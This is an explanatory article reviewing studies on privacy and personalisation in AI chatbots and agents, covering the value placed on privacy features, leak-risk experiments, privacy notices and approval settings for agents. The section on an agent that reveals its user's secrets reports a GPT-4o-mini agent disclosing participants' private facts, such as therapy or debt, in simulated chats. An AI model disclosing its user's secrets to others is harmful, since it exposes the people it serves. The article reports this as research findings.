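$$\text{value of a feature} = \frac{\text{appeal the feature adds}}{\text{appeal lost per extra dollar}}$$

Zou estimates that keeping human reviewers from reading chats was worth $11.20 a month. The feature would have that value if, for example, it added 0.56 to a plan's appeal and each extra dollar a month took away 0.05. Keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97, so people seem to object much more to a person reading their chats than to a model learning from them. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46.

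The ranking of these figures is more believable than the amounts, because nobody had to pay. Acquisti and colleagues criticised earlier studies of this type for not separating what people would pay for protection from what they would demand to give it up. The discount that would persuade someone to accept human review could be much larger than $11.20.

Willingness to share also depends on the kind of data. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed people on what they would share in return for more personalised answers. On a scale with 50 as the midpoint, willingness averaged 62.9 for chatbot history and 34.9 for search history. Respondents were also unwilling to share their email or the data on their devices, both of which the new personal agents ask for. The averages hardly changed, at 61.1 and 36.8, when the reward was a premium chatbot instead of personalisation.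 Respondents apparently cared more about which data they shared than about which of the two benefits they received.

### A known risk of a leak and an unknown one

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, had people accept or refuse personalisation for real money, though not much of it. Their 610 participants earned coins worth two cents each in an imitation online shop. The experiment had four stages:

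1. Participants stated their age, gender and income range, among other things, and made choices that measured their patience, their appetite for risk and their generosity.
2. They chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a basket personalised by an AI, worth 35. To get the personalised basket, they had to submit three facts about themselves.
3. They stated the highest price they would pay for a product worth 150 coins to them. The seller's algorithm charged 100 coins, or 130 if the AI had leaked their data to it.
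4. They bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round of shopping.

The researchers told half the participants that the chance of a leak was 30%, and the other half only that it was between 10% and 50%.

They also varied what could go wrong. The AI might leak some participants' demographic facts (age, gender and income range) and others' measured preferences. A neutral group faced no leak, but a lottery decided whether they would pay 30 extra coins for using the AI. This charge was as likely as a leak and cost the same, so if fewer people chose personalisation when a leak was possible, the reason had to be something about the leak other than the money.

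| Share who chose personalisation | Lottery, no leak | Preferences might leak | Demographic facts might leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk known to be 30% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Risk between 10% and 50% | 56% | 42% | 34% |

The threat of a leak made no measurable difference when participants knew the risk, but it put a substantial number of them off personalisation when they didn't. Demographic facts seemed to worry people more than preferences, but that difference was not significant. With about 100 people in each group, differences of up to 14 percentage points could easily arise by chance, so the threat may have had a modest effect even when participants knew the risk.

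Anyone who wanted the personalised basket had to hand over data, including people in the lottery group. Someone who disliked giving an AI personal facts would therefore have refused whichever group they were in. This reluctance largely cancels out when Erlei and colleagues compare the groups, so their experiment measures fear of a leak. It also involved no conversation, and the personalised basket was better only because the researchers had made it worth more.

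### Why an unknown risk can change the choice

The middle of the range from 10% to 50% is 30%, so a person who thought every value in it equally likely would face the same average risk as a person who knew the figure. To see how their choices could still differ, let $p$ be the chance of a leak that a participant has in mind. Let $c$ be how much the threat of a leak bothers her, apart from the money, measured in coins. She should choose personalisation if

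$$35 - 30p - c > 20$$

Suppose $c$ is 4.

| Chance of a leak she has in mind | Expected coins from personalisation | After subtracting 4 for the threat | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 28 | Accept |
| 30% | 26 | 22 | Accept |
| 45% | 21.5 | 17.5 | Refuse |
| 50% | 20 | 16 | Refuse |

She accepts if the researchers tell her the risk is 30%, but refuses if they give her only the range and she suspects the true figure is near the top. In the lottery group, $c$ is zero, so she would accept even at 45%. A pessimistic guess about the risk therefore changes the decisions of people who also mind the leak itself, which fits the pattern in the results.

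Erlei and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. A general dislike of uncertainty can't explain the results, because people in the lottery groups were about as likely to choose personalisation whether or not they knew the odds. On a five-point scale, participants who faced a possible leak also rated how betrayed it would make them feel about one point higher than those in the lottery group rated an unlucky draw. But a 2005 study that the researchers cite found evidence in the opposite direction, with people valuing their information less when they were unsure who would receive it and how it would be used.

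The formula also predicts that anyone indifferent to risk and privacy would accept at 30%, yet about half refused even in the lottery group. Some were presumably cautious about losing money, and others may have anticipated the bargaining. A participant willing to pay 100 coins for the product but not 130 would not buy it after a price rise, and would lose a profit of 50 coins. Her expected return from personalisation would be 35 − 0.3 × 50 = 20, no better than the standard basket.

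Maria doesn't know how likely her chat history is to leak, so her decision about connecting an account is more like the bottom row of the results than the top. She may refuse because she values her privacy highly or because she guessed a high risk, and she may accept simply because she guessed a low one.

### Bids for a guarantee

In the fourth stage, participants could bid up to 30 coins for the safety label. The computer then drew a random price from the same range, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them, because a higher bid could make them overpay and a lower one could make them miss a price they would have been willing to pay.

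The label should have been worth at most 15 coins, because it secured a 35-coin basket for people who could already get a 20-coin basket without risk. People who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues had predicted that the first group would bid less, because they had accepted the risk and so seemed less bothered by it. They conclude that people want certainty about privacy enough to overpay for it.

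That conclusion goes too far. People bid no more when they faced a leak than when they faced the lottery, so the overbidding may have had little to do with privacy. The overbidding was also small, less than three coins (about five cents). And because 15 was the middle of the permitted range, even random bids would have averaged close to the correct answer.

Participants' bids for the next round, which they could revise after learning that their data had leaked, are better evidence that they cared about it. Those whose preferences had leaked raised their bids by an average of 3.65 coins, and those whose demographic facts had leaked raised theirs by 2.86. People who had lost just as much money through bad luck in the lottery lowered theirs by 0.23.

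In the second round, people whose data had leaked were more likely than others to choose personalisation. The researchers mention habituation and resignation as possible reasons. A simpler one is that only people who had chosen personalisation in the first round could have their data leaked, so this group already favoured it.

### Explaining how a service uses data

Erlei and colleagues recommend that services give users more precise information about risk. Most privacy notices instead describe what a company collects and why. In *Beyond the Personalization–Privacy Paradox*, Karwatzki, Dytynko and colleagues (2017) tested whether such explanations make people more willing to disclose personal information.

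In one experiment, 286 people in Germany saw screenshots of a planned website for finding concerts and other events. One version let users search by taste or category. A more personalised version also offered tailored recommendations and an individual newsletter. Half the participants saw only a link to the privacy policy, while the others saw a plain account of what the site would collect, what it would use the data for and how long it would keep them. All participants then rated how willing they would be to give the site their information.

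The explanation had no significant effect, although participants clearly noticed it. Karwatzki and colleagues suggest that it reassured people about the company's fairness but reminded them how much data the company wanted. The explanation also left out the likelihood of a leak, which was the information that mattered in the shopping experiment.

Personalisation made people more willing to disclose only if they placed less value on privacy. The researchers had divided participants at the median score on a privacy questionnaire. The half who valued privacy less were more willing to disclose to the more personalised site, while the other half were almost equally willing for both sites. The two halves hardly differed in their willingness for the less personalised site. Averaging across all participants would have hidden the difference in how the two halves responded to personalisation.

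These were stated intentions about a site that nobody could use. The researchers also measured how much people valued privacy instead of assigning it at random, so some other difference between the two halves could explain why they responded differently.

### An agent that reveals its user's secrets

A service can also give users more say over what an agent does with their data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested this with 450 Americans. Each participant typed in real facts about their life, including three they would not want colleagues or relatives to know. The questionnaire's examples included a therapy appointment and credit card debt. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini then took the participant's place in a simulated group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a discussion of a family holiday.

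The researchers varied how much the agent could access (everything, everything except the secrets, or nothing) and how freely it could act. One version needed the participant's approval for every message, another sent messages by itself but stopped to ask when a separate program detected sensitive information, and a third never asked. Each of the nine combinations had 50 participants.

The table shows their estimates of privacy concern on a seven-point scale. Each figure is the difference from the level of concern about an agent that had full access and needed approval for every message.

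| | Full access | Everything except secrets | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every message | 0 | −1.39 | −2.07 |
| User approves flagged messages only | −0.79 | −1.45 | −1.04 |
| User approves nothing | −0.23 | −1.75 | −1.44 |

Full access caused the most concern regardless of how freely the agent could act. When participants approved every message, full access also lowered trust by about 0.9 points and willingness to use the agent again by about 1 point, compared with either of the more restricted versions.

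These participants were reacting to what the agent revealed as well as to its access. The agent had instructions to use relevant information from the profile and none to withhold anything. Everyone in the full-access groups saw it reveal at least one of their secrets, and the average was 2.4 secrets. An agent that knew the same secrets but didn't reveal them might have caused much less concern.

Access to the secrets also did not make the agent more helpful with the task. Among people whose agent had full access, 81% found it useful, compared with 89% of those whose agent knew everything except the secrets and 86% of those whose agent knew nothing. The experiment shows that people dislike a careless agent, but it gave participants no benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy.

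### Perceived control

Asking only about flagged messages made the full-access agent more acceptable. Compared with approving everything, it lowered concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49, but did not significantly increase people's willingness to use the agent again. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this effect to perceived control, which they measured by asking people how strongly they agreed that they could control who got their data, how the agent used it and what it revealed.

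Participants who approved only flagged messages scored 0.48 points higher on perceived control, on a five-point scale, than those who approved everything. Each extra point of perceived control was associated with 0.48 points less concern. Control therefore accounts for 0.48 × 0.48 ≈ 0.23 points of the reduction in concern, less than a third of the total. That share is uncertain because participants rated control and concern in the same questionnaire, so feeling less worried could have made them feel more in control.

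People felt less in control when they could check everything, which seems odd. The researchers suggest that constant requests tire users and push responsibility onto them, whereas occasional warnings prompt them to decide when the decision matters.

They also emphasise that full access raised concern by 0.24 points over no access when the agent asked only about flagged messages, compared with 2.07 points when it asked about every message. But more than half of that difference arose because the agent with no personal data caused about one point more concern when it asked only about flagged messages. Perhaps people disliked an agent that had no data about them and sent nearly all its messages without asking.

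Feeling in control did not clearly help people protect themselves. Of the 50 people whose full-access agent asked only about flagged messages, 34 noticed that it had revealed something sensitive. So did 31 of the 50 who approved every message and 29 of the 50 who approved none. Zhang and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the difference of three people between the first two groups could easily be chance. Checking every message also led slightly more people to remove at least one sensitive detail, with 30 of the 31 who noticed doing so, compared with 28 of the 34 in the flagged-message group.

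Across all three groups, 37% of participants missed the leak, even though they had marked the information as secret only minutes earlier. The detection program almost never raised a false alarm, but it also missed about 16% of the messages that revealed something sensitive. An agent that asks its user only when it detects a problem would send those messages without asking, while the user may feel well protected.

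Maria would probably find an agent that asked before mentioning her dialysis to a hotel more pleasant to use than one that asked about every email. If the hotel doesn't need to know about her dialysis, an agent that couldn't see her diagnosis while writing the email would be safer than either.

### Small stakes, paid participants and short sessions

These experiments involved tiny amounts of money. In the imitation shop, the average gain from personalisation at a 30% risk was six coins, or 12 cents, and a leak usually cost 60 cents. Ethics rules also prevented the researchers from exposing anyone's data to strangers, so the only recipient was a pricing algorithm. Someone who would risk 60 cents might not risk an employer finding out about an illness. But real leaks usually cause harm much later, if at all, and people may give a distant loss less weight than one they face within half an hour.

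The participants probably include few people who firmly refuse to share data. Erlei and colleagues recruited only people who had completed at least 100 earlier tasks on a paid research platform. These people had probably already told many researchers their age and income. Zhang and colleagues paid $2.80 for a session in which people had to type in three secrets. Anyone who thought this was too little could decline and would not appear in the results.

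Being paid by the task also gives people a reason to hurry. *The antecedents and moderators of online privacy disclosure perceptions and behaviours*, a doctoral thesis from the London School of Economics, describes randomised experiments with 2,776 people in which time pressure reduced disclosure of sensitive information. Paid participants could therefore be generally more willing than most people to share data, but more guarded when they rush.

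A single session can't show how people feel about an agent once they are used to it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot with no personalisation, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one with a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. A person who refused personalisation on the first day might therefore accept it on the fifth, even if the benefits and risks were the same.

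Akbulut and colleagues found that personalisation affected people's attitudes and behaviour in seeking advice and sharing information. But participants couldn't choose which chatbot they got, so the study can't show how many would have agreed to a personalised one. A chatbot company could find out by switching memory on for a random half of its new users and off for the rest, then checking after six months how many in each group had changed the setting.
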